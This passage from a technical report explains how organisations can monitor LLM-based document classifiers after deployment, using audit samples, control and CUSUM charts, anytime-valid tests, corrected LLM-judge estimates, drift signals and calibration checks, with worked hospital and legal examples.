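To catch changes it hasn't been told about, the team has to run the set on a schedule, such as once a week. It can compare the new answers with the previous ones on the same documents, which requires no new labelling. If far more answers differ than usual, something in the configuration has changed.

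The test set becomes less representative as incoming documents gradually change, and a steady score is then weak evidence of current accuracy. The team can add recent documents from time to time, but it should then run the current version on both the old and the new set. Otherwise, it may mistake a lower score caused by harder documents for a worse model.

Like any test sample, the set also loses its value if people use it to improve the prompt. The person who runs the test can give the prompt writer only the totals from it, along with a separate set of documents to work on. If the team uses those totals to choose between many prompts, it should hold back a batch of documents for the final choice.

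### A monitoring panel for patient-facing models

A hospital can also check a model for changes without using any documents. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel* (Harada, 2026) borrows the idea from medical laboratories, which regularly run samples with known values through their machines. On March 25, 2026, Harada put 190 comparisons to ChatGPT 5.4 through its consumer interface, which does not reveal the exact version. Each comparison asked the model to imagine two things as solids of the same size and choose the harder one. The things included ten materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five concepts (life, kindness, silence, justice and death).

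A statistical model turned the choices into a scale on which marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. Death scored 87 and kindness 14. The panel repeated 64 pairs, and ChatGPT chose the same winner every time. Changing the style or language of the prompt reversed none of 36 pairs, while a broader change to the prompt reversed three. A second model, run on a local computer, was consistent on only 58 of the 64 repeated pairs and rated a plastic sheet harder than steel.

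The study ran in a single session, so it does not show that the panel can detect an update. A change in the hardness of "justice" also would not show whether a classifier now misses more pneumonia notes. Labelled documents are a better test of a document classifier. A panel like this is most useful where a court order or privacy law prevents an organisation from keeping labelled documents, although invented documents on the right subject would be closer to the task.

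### Measuring variation between runs

The same model version can label the same document differently on different runs. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, ChatGPT 4o sorted 3,831 eye referrals with 72.3% accuracy on the first of three runs and 68.1% on the second. It gave only 72% of the referrals the same label in all three. A team that tested once before an update and once after could have wrongly blamed the update for a four-point drop.

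Other set-ups vary far less. In Chen and colleagues' test, models with a temperature of zero gave almost identical answers over ten runs. Models with a fixed temperature of 1.0 gave their most common answer 93% to 100% of the time. When Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times, the share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Before comparing versions, a team should run the current one several times. If two runs of the same version disagree on 20 of 1,000 documents, 25 disagreements with a new version are little evidence of a real change. The team should compare the labels document by document. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* checked stability by confirming that the numbers of right and wrong labels stayed the same over repeated runs, but those numbers also stay the same if one document's label changes from right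 to wrong and another's from wrong to right.

Chen and colleagues compared models on the majority answer from ten runs, which removes most of the random variation. A hospital that will run each note through the model only once should also report single-run accuracy, because patients will get the single-run result.

### Comparing two versions on the same documents

Suppose a team runs the old and new versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 labelled documents. The new version misclassifies 30 documents that the old one got right and correctly classifies 12 that the old one got wrong.

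| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 882 | 118 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has fallen by 1.8 points, from 90% to 88.2%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the loss. It ignores the 958 documents on which both versions were right or both were wrong, since these can't favour either one:

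statistic = (broken − repaired)² / (broken + repaired) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7

If the versions were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of doing better on any of the 42 remaining documents, as in a coin toss. A result at least this lopsided would then occur only about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). With fewer than about 25 such documents, the team should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

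Two separate samples of 1,000 documents would probably miss this loss, because one sample might contain harder documents than the other. A fall from 90% to 88.2% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about one time in four.

The overall figure can also understate the damage. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 documents are relevant, and 20 of the 30 broken labels and 2 of the 12 repaired ones belong to relevant documents. Recall falls by nine points, while the number of false positives stays the same. The team should therefore apply the test to the relevant documents separately. In this example, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.0001.

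Even if McNemar's test finds no significant loss, the new version still has to meet the pass mark and pass a non-inferiority test against the old one.

### Running both versions before switching

A fixed test set can't include problems that appear only in current documents, so the next step is to run the old and new versions on current documents. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes "silent deployment", in which a new system runs beside routine work without affecting any result. OpenAI advises customers to compare both models' outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before they switch.

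Comparing the old and new versions needs little labelling, because people have to read only the documents on which they disagree. Suppose a hospital runs both versions on 10,000 new notes and they disagree on 240. An expert, who doesn't know which version gave which answer, finds the old one right on 150 and the new one right on 90. Switching would have produced 60 more wrong labels. This comparison doesn't measure either version's recall, because nobody has looked for the relevant notes that both missed.

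This requires both versions to be available, so a 60-day notice period leaves perhaps a month for it after the first tests. A law firm with a fixed collection of documents may be able to avoid the problem by classifying them all before the old version is retired.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plan is a useful example of deciding beforehand how to handle updates. A manufacturer submits the plan when it asks the agency to authorise a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If a later change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can make it without a new submission.

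The law doesn't require such a plan for most document classifiers, but an organisation can still write a short one. A hospital might accept a new version from the same vendor if recall on 400 relevant test notes is at least 85% and the confidence interval for the change in recall rules out a loss of more than five percentage points. It might let the clinical lead approve small changes to the prompt, and require a new baseline test for any model from a different vendor. Nobody can describe a vendor's next model in advance, so the plan should specify the test and the pass mark, not the model. Parties to a lawsuit could put similar terms in their ESI protocol, so that an update halfway through the review doesn't force them to renegotiate the whole protocol.

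## Monitoring with regular checks by people

A fixed test set shows whether a new configuration handles old documents as well as the previous one did. To check whether the classifier still works on incoming documents, the organisation needs people to label some of them. It draws a new random sample, called an audit sample, every week or month for as long as it uses the classifier. It samples from both the selected and the discarded documents, and people label them by the same rules as in the baseline test.

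*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that clinicians mostly check medical AI by hand and sporadically, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. The paper covers predictive models, not LLMs, but its proposal applies to both. It recommends testing whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, because tests on very large samples will detect changes too small to matter.

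### Why the sample needs discarded documents

Regular checks need to include documents the classifier did not select, because the people who read the selected documents never see the relevant ones it missed. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 notes a week, of which 200 are relevant, and a model update makes the classifier mark fewer notes. Any relevant notes it stops marking can then be found only by checking the unmarked ones.

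| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant notes found | 160 | 120 |
| Relevant notes missed | 40 | 80 |
| Other notes wrongly marked | 80 | 60 |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |

A nurse who reads the marked notes sees two correct marks for every wrong one, both before and after the update. The classifier misses twice as many notes after the update, but the nurse doesn't see this because nobody reads the discarded notes.

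Auditing the discard set finds the problem slowly because missed notes are rare there. If the hospital labels 300 discarded notes a week, it can expect to find about one relevant note a week before the update and two or three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over 13 weeks the expected totals are 16 and 32, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Labelling more of the notes that scored just below the threshold would reveal the problem sooner, as it does in a baseline test. The hospital should record errors among marked and discarded notes separately, because the overall error rate rises only from 1.2% to 1.4% even though misses double.

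### Corrections by users

Users' corrections provide labels without extra review, but their number depends on how carefully people check, and they miss errors in the documents the classifier discards. Suppose a classifier sends a nurse 1,000 notes in January, 100 of them wrongly marked, and the nurse corrects 80. In June, 150 of 1,000 are wrong, but the nurse has come to trust the system and corrects only 60. The recorded error rate has fallen from 8% to 6%, while the real rate among these notes has risen from 10% to 15%.

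A drop in corrections can also mean that the model has improved. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, studied notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and clinicians' edits to them, before and after a known model update. After the update, clinicians made fewer edits that restructured the note or removed unneeded content. Many of the rheumatologists using the scribe said its drafts had improved, so better drafts probably explain the change. But the paper also lists automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output, as a possible cause of such shifts, and the edits alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

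Corrections are still useful for finding mistakes to investigate and for adding difficult documents to a test set. To estimate accuracy from corrections, an organisation first has to measure what share of errors its users catch. It can do this by having an expert label a random sample of the documents users have checked.

### Control charts

A control chart plots the error rate from each audit sample against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. Factories have used such charts for about a century. The usual limit lies three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the normal error rate:

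limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of documents in each sample. Suppose a hospital's classifier normally sends 5% of patients' messages to the wrong department, and its error rate then rises to 10% and stays there.

| | 100 messages a week | 25 messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Errors that trigger an alert | 12 | 5 |
| Chance of an alert each week at a 10% error rate | 30% | 10% |
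| Average wait for an alert | 3.4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Average time between false alerts at a 5% error rate | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |

When the error rate has doubled, the alert takes about three weeks on average with 100 messages a week. With 25 a week it takes about ten weeks, because one bad week is much weaker evidence in a smaller sample. The time people take to label the sample adds to the delay.

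The hospital also needs a good estimate of the normal error rate. If the true rate was 6% all along, the chart with 100 messages a week would give a false alert about every 14 months instead of every four and a half years.

For recall, n counts only the relevant documents. When these are rare, a random sample of 100 is far too small for a weekly chart, so the organisation has to plot recall over longer periods or use a stratified sample. Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. A hospital may therefore want separate charts for a few important groups, although each additional chart adds false alerts.

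### CUSUM charts for small, lasting changes

An ordinary control chart judges each week separately, so it can miss a run of slightly bad weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors this week − k)

The allowance k lies between the number of errors expected in a normal week and the number expected after a decline. With 25 messages a week, the hospital expects 1.25 errors normally and 2.5 if the error rate has doubled, so it might set k at 2 and raise an alert when the total reaches 4. Weeks with fewer than k errors lower the total, but never below zero, so a long run of them does not delay the alert if accuracy later declines.

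| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 25 messages | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| CUSUM total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The CUSUM chart raises an alert in week 6. The ordinary chart never does, because no single week has five errors. Over many such declines, the average waits would be:

| | Ordinary chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate rises to 8% | 22 weeks | 15 weeks |
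| Error rate rises to 10% | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Time between false alerts at 5% | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |

The CUSUM chart detects a gradual decline faster than the ordinary chart and gives fewer false alerts. It is less sensitive to a sudden collapse, because starting from zero it needs six errors in a single week to raise an alert, while the ordinary chart needs five. A hospital worried about both kinds of decline can run both charts on the same labels, but will get more false alerts.

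### Why weekly significance tests give false alarms

Instead of a control chart, a team might run an ordinary significance test every week and raise an alert whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Adding each week's labels to the earlier ones and testing the growing total reduces the problem but does not remove it. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 32% after 50. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually get a significant result.

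Anytime-valid tests let people check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is above 5%. After each audited document, the gambler's money changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (x − 0.05))

Here x is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at about 1.05, an error doubles the money and a correct label reduces it by about 5%. If the error rate is 5%, gains and losses balance on average, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. If the money reaches $20, the team can reject the claim that the error rate is still 5% or lower, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole period.

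If the error rate is 10% from the start, reaching $20 takes roughly 160 documents on average. But if the classifier first works well for a year, the gambler is left with almost nothing, and winning the money back after a decline would take a long time. The scribe-monitoring paper describes a solution, which is to start a new $1 bet at every document and track either the most valuable bet (a form of CUSUM) or the total. Alerting when the tracked amount reaches $5,200 then guarantees an average of at least 5,200 documents between false alerts, or a year at 100 documents a week.

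That guarantee is cautious. In the hospital example, false alerts would in practice be much rarer than once a year, but this version would need nearly 400 documents to detect the rise to 10%, slightly more than the ordinary chart. A team with a steady sample and a well-measured error rate can therefore use a CUSUM chart with a calculated limit. Betting is more useful when people want to change the sample size, or choose which documents to label, as results come in.

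### An audit that searches for weak categories

Most of the labels in a random audit go to documents the classifier handles well. An adaptive audit instead uses each result to decide what to label next. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues used the existing human labels to test one on the pipeline that extracts social circumstances from clinical notes.

The audit starts with 20 randomly chosen cases, each pairing a note with a category. After each new human label, a program retrains a small group of neural networks to predict, from the text of the note and the category's definition, where the pipeline is likely to be wrong. If the program predicts less than 83% agreement with people for the worst 5% of cases, it draws the next case from them. Otherwise it draws a case for which its predictions are less certain. A betting test checks whether any group that makes up at least 5% of the cases has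 less than 83% agreement with people.

The pipeline would have passed a check of its average agreement (88%), even though agreement was below 83% in 11 of the 28 categories. The audit learned to sample these categories more often without being given a list of them. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the audit sampled it was −0.84, where −1 would mean that a weaker category always got more samples. The best version of the audit found the pipeline's weakness more often, and with fewer labels, than audits with a fixed sampling plan. Only an auditor who already knew about a weak category did better.

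These were repeated simulations on existing labels, each using up to 400 labels, so the method still needs a trial in which experts label documents as the program selects them. Passing such an audit is also weaker evidence than failing it. In a separate simulation with a planted weakness, audits with poor sampling plans often passed the faulty model because they never sampled the cases where it was weak.

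An adaptive sample, like any set of hand-picked cases, cannot measure the overall error rate, so it does not replace a random sample. A hospital could label mostly randomly sampled documents, use the rest of its labels to search for weak categories, and keep the two sets of results separate.

### Adding an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a second language model that labels the same documents or grades the classifier's answers. It can check thousands of documents for the cost of having an expert read a few, but it also makes mistakes. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. They found that agreement with experts, where it was measured, was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

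Suppose a judge catches 70% of the classifier's wrong labels and wrongly objects to 5% of its correct ones. If the classifier's error rate is 5%, the judge objects to 8.25% of its labels. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the judge objects to 11.5%. The objection rate is higher than the error rate in both cases, but it rises by only 3.25 percentage points when the error rate rises by five.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, removes this distortion if the judge's error rates are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing down where the judge's objections come from:

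share objected to = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Sensitivity here is the share of wrong labels the judge catches (70%), and specificity is the share of correct labels it accepts (95%). Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (share objected to + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65, or 10%, which is the true error rate.

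In practice, people have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from documents they have labelled themselves, so those estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It also gives a formula for how accurate the judge must be before its corrected estimate is more precise than one from the same human labels alone. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the judge must correctly assess about 93% of the classifier's correct labels and about 93% of its wrong ones. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, both figures rise to about 96%. None of the seven judges compared on a test of chatbot preferences was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, was on an easier test.

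The correction works especially badly when misses are rare. The classifier described earlier discarded 97,600 documents, 400 of them relevant. A judge that finds 90% of the relevant ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others (a specificity of 98%) would flag 2,304 documents. If the team knew these rates exactly, the correction would give the right answer, 400. But if the team estimated specificity at 98.5%, it would give about 950, and at 97.5% it would give a negative number. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled irrelevant documents. It makes more sense for people to read a sample of the documents the judge flagged and a random sample of those it did not, then weight the results as in any stratified sample.

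### Correcting the judge with fresh human labels

Prediction-powered estimation uses the human labels more directly. It takes the judge's average on all the documents and adds the difference between people and the judge on a random sample that both have labelled:

estimate = judge's average on all documents + (human average − judge's average on the human-labelled sample)

Suppose the judge marks 11.5% of 10,000 labels as wrong. People check a random 400 of these labels and find 11% wrong, while the judge marked 12.5% of the same 400 as wrong. The estimated error rate is 11.5% + (11% − 12.5%), or 10%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the human-checked sample measures the judge's bias on current documents. Compared with using the human checks alone, including the judge makes the estimate more precise if the judge is good and less precise if it is bad.

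A refinement of prediction-powered estimation gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. With the best weight, 400 human labels and the judge in this example give an estimate about as precise as 640 human labels alone. Using the same 400 labels for the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an estimate only as precise as about 240 human labels alone. Prediction-powered estimation is therefore the better choice for an audit with fresh labels every month.

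Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the human labels are old. Suppose people measured the judge's bias when the classifier's error rate was 5% and the judge objected to 8.25% of labels, so the correction was −3.25 points. If the error rate has since risen to 10%, the judge objects to 11.5% of labels, and the old correction gives an estimated error rate of only 8.25%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same is a strong assumption, because new kinds of document can change how well the judge works.

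### Prediction-powered monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this estimate into an ongoing check. At each step, the method combines a few human labels with a larger number of labels from a judge to update a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alert when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerated increase. The lower limit is anytime-valid, so people can check it at every step.

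In one experiment, the monitored system was a small language model answering multiple-choice questions. Each step supplied one question with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added questions the model could not answer correctly, and the model's average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alert at around step 500, and the same kind of test using only human labels raised one at around step 530.

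The judge therefore shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to about 220. This modest gain saved 30 human labels but required thousands of judge labels. Better judges helped more, with the average alert coming at about step 509 for the weakest of five judges and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1. Newer models might do better still, but a judge can only reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few human labels.

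The method also averages over the whole period since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a decline after a long period of good performance. If a classifier has had a 5% error rate for 100 weeks and the rate then doubles, the average takes 67 weeks to pass 7%, even if every error is known. An organisation using this method should restart the average regularly or use a CUSUM chart alongside it.

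### When the judge misses the same errors

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose the classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 10% because patients have started using new slang that the judge also misreads. The judge still catches 70% of the old kind of error, but only 10% of the new kind. The share of labels it flags rises only from 8.25% to 8.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the judge's old sensitivity, gives an error rate of 5.4%, so the team would see almost no change.

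Prediction-powered estimation with fresh, random human labels would still give about 10% on average. But the judge would add little, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels. The team would therefore need enough of them to detect a decline without the judge.

Using a judge from a different company may reduce the overlap but does not guarantee independent mistakes. Asking the same judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated judgments added little when their errors were correlated, and that scores can change when only the judge has changed. A team should therefore pin the judge's version, as it pins the classifier's, and re-test the judge before replacing it.

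A judge's accuracy also depends on which model's answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses at random. For one judge, this number was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 makes any sampling error about 11 times larger. Applying one correction to both models even led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

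People therefore need to audit the judge on the outputs of the classifier it checks, and repeat the audit when that classifier's configuration changes. They should label a random sample without seeing either model's answer. The sample must include documents on which the judge and the classifier agree, because mistakes that both models make appear only there. Sensitivity, the share of the classifier's errors that the judge catches, is the hardest part to measure. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of documents, a sample of 400 contains about 40 errors, and a judge that catches 28 of them has a sensitivity between 55% and 82%.

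## Monitoring when correct labels are missing

People can label only a small share of the documents a classifier handles, and an audit may take weeks to show a decline. Software can measure proxy signals sooner, and across all documents, because they don't require correct labels. These signals include document length, the share of documents the classifier marks relevant, and its confidence. A change in one can be an early hint of degradation, but none of them measures accuracy.

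### Changes in the documents

The easiest signals to collect come from the incoming documents. Each week, software can record their average length, the mix of languages and file types, and the share of files with no readable text. It can also check text extraction by measuring the share of extracted words that appear in a dictionary. If that share drops from 97% to 85% for scanned letters, the scanning software has probably started to misread them. These measurements are useful because they suggest a cause that someone can check by opening a few files.

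They do not show a change of subject, which the team can look for with embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces from a document, and documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest check measures the distance between the average embedding of the baseline documents and the average embedding of this month's documents. To learn how much distance chance alone produces, the team can repeat the calculation on random batches of baseline documents. The average can stay the same even if the documents have changed, for example when half shift in one direction and half in the opposite one.

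A domain classifier is a small model that detects changes in documents by learning to tell old ones from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested one on tables of numbers from a survey of household spending. When they added random noise to the data, the domain classifier raised an alert on every batch, but the model they were monitoring worked as well as before. Its ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, went from 87.00% to 86.99%. A law firm could get the same kind of alert when a client adds a new footer to its emails.

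### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, summarises how far a mix of categories has moved:

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a law firm's documents shift from emails towards chat messages:

| | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 70% | 55% | 0.036 |
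| PDFs | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Chat messages | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.174 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes these cut-offs to Lewis, who wrote a text on credit scoring. The cut-offs are the same however many documents the team compares. The review also describes an alternative from Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a standard statistical distribution and argued for cut-offs based on that distribution.

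If a team sorts two samples of 100 documents each into ten categories, the PSI will exceed 0.1 more than 80% of the time by chance alone. With 10,000 documents in each sample, it will almost never exceed 0.006 by chance.

The usual cut-offs are also much too high for rare categories. In the example from the start of this report, a fall in recall from 80% to 60% lowered the share of documents marked relevant from 2.4% to 2.0%. The PSI for that change is 0.0007, which counts as no change under the rule. With 100,000 documents in each period, a significance test would easily detect the fall in share. The PSI also becomes infinite when a category is empty in one period but not the other.

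### Changes in the classifier's answers

The share of documents marked relevant depends on three things:

share marked = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

A team can't calculate recall from this equation without knowing the other two quantities. The fall from 2.4% to 2.0% could equally mean that recall was still 80% and relevant documents had fallen from 2% to 1.5% of the total. A team that sees such a fall has to label some documents to find out which happened.

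Refusals and malformed answers are easier to interpret, because each one is clearly a failure. A model might refuse to process a statement about a sexual assault, or return a paragraph where the software expects one word. The software should count these answers separately and send the documents to a person. If it records them as "not relevant", a rise in refusals will look like a fall in the prevalence of relevant documents.

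If the classifier uses several categories, the team can track the share of documents in each, including "borderline" and "none of these". It can also count answers separately for each clinic, custodian or group of patients. Zafar and colleagues' tests on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend show why separate counts help. After they added strong noise to defendants' age and race, the model's false positive rate in one group rose from 38% to 70%, while its accuracy in that group fell only from 64% to 60%. For accuracy to fall so little, the model must also have caught more of the people who did reoffend, so it must have been marking many more people in that group as likely to reoffend. Counting those predictions would have revealed the change without any labels.

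### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some classifiers give each document a probability of being relevant. If these probabilities are calibrated, so that about 90% of the documents scored 0.9 are relevant, and likewise for other scores, a team can estimate recall without labels. The sum of the probabilities for all documents is the expected number of relevant documents, and the sum for the documents the classifier marked relevant is the expected number it found. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the estimated recall.

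Suppose a hospital's classifier scores 10,000 notes and marks those above 0.5:

| Score | Notes | Expected relevant notes | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 135 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | No |
| 0.004 | 9,750 | 39 | No |

The estimated recall is 135 / 204, or 66%, but this figure depends heavily on the lowest scores. If the classifier had given those 9,750 notes a score of 0.001 instead of 0.004, the estimate would have been 77%, and with a score of 0.01 it would have been 51%. An error of less than one percentage point in the lowest scores can make a mediocre classifier look good or bad. Checking scores that low takes thousands of labelled documents. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which presents a tool for such estimates on medical images, also notes that confidence scores have worked well on balanced test data but do not address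 rare classes.

Confidence-based estimates can still be more informative than a drift detector. In Zafar and colleagues' survey test, estimated and true performance both stayed steady. On another dataset, where noise cut the ROC AUC from 90% to 81%, the estimate triggered an alert. Their full framework did worse because it combines several signals and recommends an audit if any one changes. It recommended an audit in all 22 tests, including one in which the model's ROC AUC had not changed.

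Calibration can also fail when prevalence changes. In the subpoena case that Keeling and colleagues studied, 85% of the documents that aiR graded "relevant" were relevant, so a firm could have treated that grade as a probability of 0.85. If 7.3% of all the documents had been relevant, rather than 35%, and aiR's error rates had stayed the same, only 45% of the documents with that grade would have been relevant. Other changes in the documents can have a similar effect. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on one population frequently give unreliable confidence on another.

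### Can a language model's confidence be trusted?

Software can get a confidence score from an LLM by reading the probability the model assigned to the word "relevant", asking the model to state a percentage, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that different kinds of confidence are not interchangeable, since a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Many users see only the generated text, so a stated percentage may be all they can get.

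The confidence an LLM states in its answers is usually too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found this across models, subjects and ways of asking. The stated values also tend to cluster. If a model gives 95% confidence for nearly every document, its average confidence will hardly change when accuracy falls, and no threshold can separate the doubtful documents from the rest.

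One remedy, used in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), is to average the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probability. If a model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the averaged score is 92. Two documents that both received "95" can then get different scores. This works only if the vendor reveals the probabilities.

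Researchers disagree about whether word probabilities are better than stated confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that models trained by reinforcement learning usually do worse when they state their confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions, and finds that which is better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. An organisation therefore has to test calibration on its own labelled documents. It can group the documents by score, compare each group's average score with the share of its documents that are relevant, and replace the scores with the observed shares. It should repeat the test after every change to the model or prompt.

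### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for documents on which several plausible models trained on the same examples disagree. Such models tend to agree on familiar documents, so if they start to disagree, the new documents may be of a kind the examples did not cover.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

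1. **Train.** The last layer of the model learns a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. Sampling from that range gives many slightly different versions of the model.
2. **Calibrate.** The method draws a batch of ordinary cases and finds the version that disagrees most often with the main model. It records that disagreement rate, then repeats the process on many batches to learn the normal range.
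3. **Monitor.** It calculates the same figure for each batch of new cases and raises an alert if the result is higher than, say, 95% of the normal ones.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient in general internal medicine will die within 14 days. First they trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each half-year afterwards. The patients changed over time but the model's performance hardly did, and D3M raised few alerts, while some other drift detectors raised many. Then they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including D3M, detected it. On this data, D3M gave fewer false alarms than some other detectors but didn't catch more failures.

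D3M was less reliable on small batches. With 50 cases from a public heart disease dataset on which the model was known to do worse, it raised an alert 69% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between runs. The best competing method raised an alert 98% of the time.

A law firm that rents an LLM from a vendor cannot use D3M as designed because it cannot retrain the model's last layer. It could instead run two prompts or two models and count how often they disagree. This is a reasonable signal, but Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical guarantees do not cover it, and the firm would need its own audit data to learn what a rise in disagreement usually means.

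### Detecting an update to an AI scribe

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to measure. In their October 2026 study of AI-drafted notes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Zhou and colleagues tested monitors that select what to measure as the data arrive. The vendor had updated the AI scribe's model for rheumatology on February 25, 2026, and disclosed little about the update except its date. The researchers used 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. For each note, they compared the AI's draft with the version the clinician signed.

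The adaptive monitors use an anytime-valid betting test, as some audits do. Before each new note arrives, a monitor estimates how recent notes differ from earlier ones and bets that the next note will show that difference. It settles the bet by comparing that note with 30 notes from before the update.

One of these monitors searched for differences in the embeddings, and a second used features that another program had extracted from them. A third had GPT-4.1-mini propose yes-or-no questions about the notes. The fourth, an ensemble, averaged the first and third. The researchers compared all four with fixed monitors, which look for one difference chosen beforehand, such as the distance from a typical old note.

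Every adaptive monitor was substantially faster than the fixed ones, and the ensemble and the embedding monitor were the fastest. The update had changed the whole structure of the drafts, and embeddings capture structure well. The question-based monitor performed best in a separate test on restaurant reviews, where the only planned change was that more reviews mentioned the ambiance. The ensemble is therefore the better choice for a hospital that does not know what kind of change to expect, because it came first or second in every test.

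The question-based monitor was slower on the clinical notes, but UCSF's AI operations team found it more useful because it could show what had changed. The table lists some of its questions, paraphrased, and how often the answer was yes.

| Question | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft include unneeded non-clinical information? | 93% | 60% |
| Does the edit remove redundant or irrelevant content? | 91% | 68% |
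| Does the draft omit or misstate treatment details? | 59% | 43% |
| Does the edit correct or improve diagnostic information? | 38% | 59% |
| Does the edit correct inaccuracies, such as in medication orders? | 54% | 74% |

The first three rows suggest better drafts, which matches what many of the rheumatologists reported. The last two could mean that the new model made more clinical mistakes, or that clinicians had less clutter to delete and so paid more attention to the content. The monitor chose these questions because their answers seemed to have changed, so they probably exaggerate the size of the shift. The answers also came from a language model.

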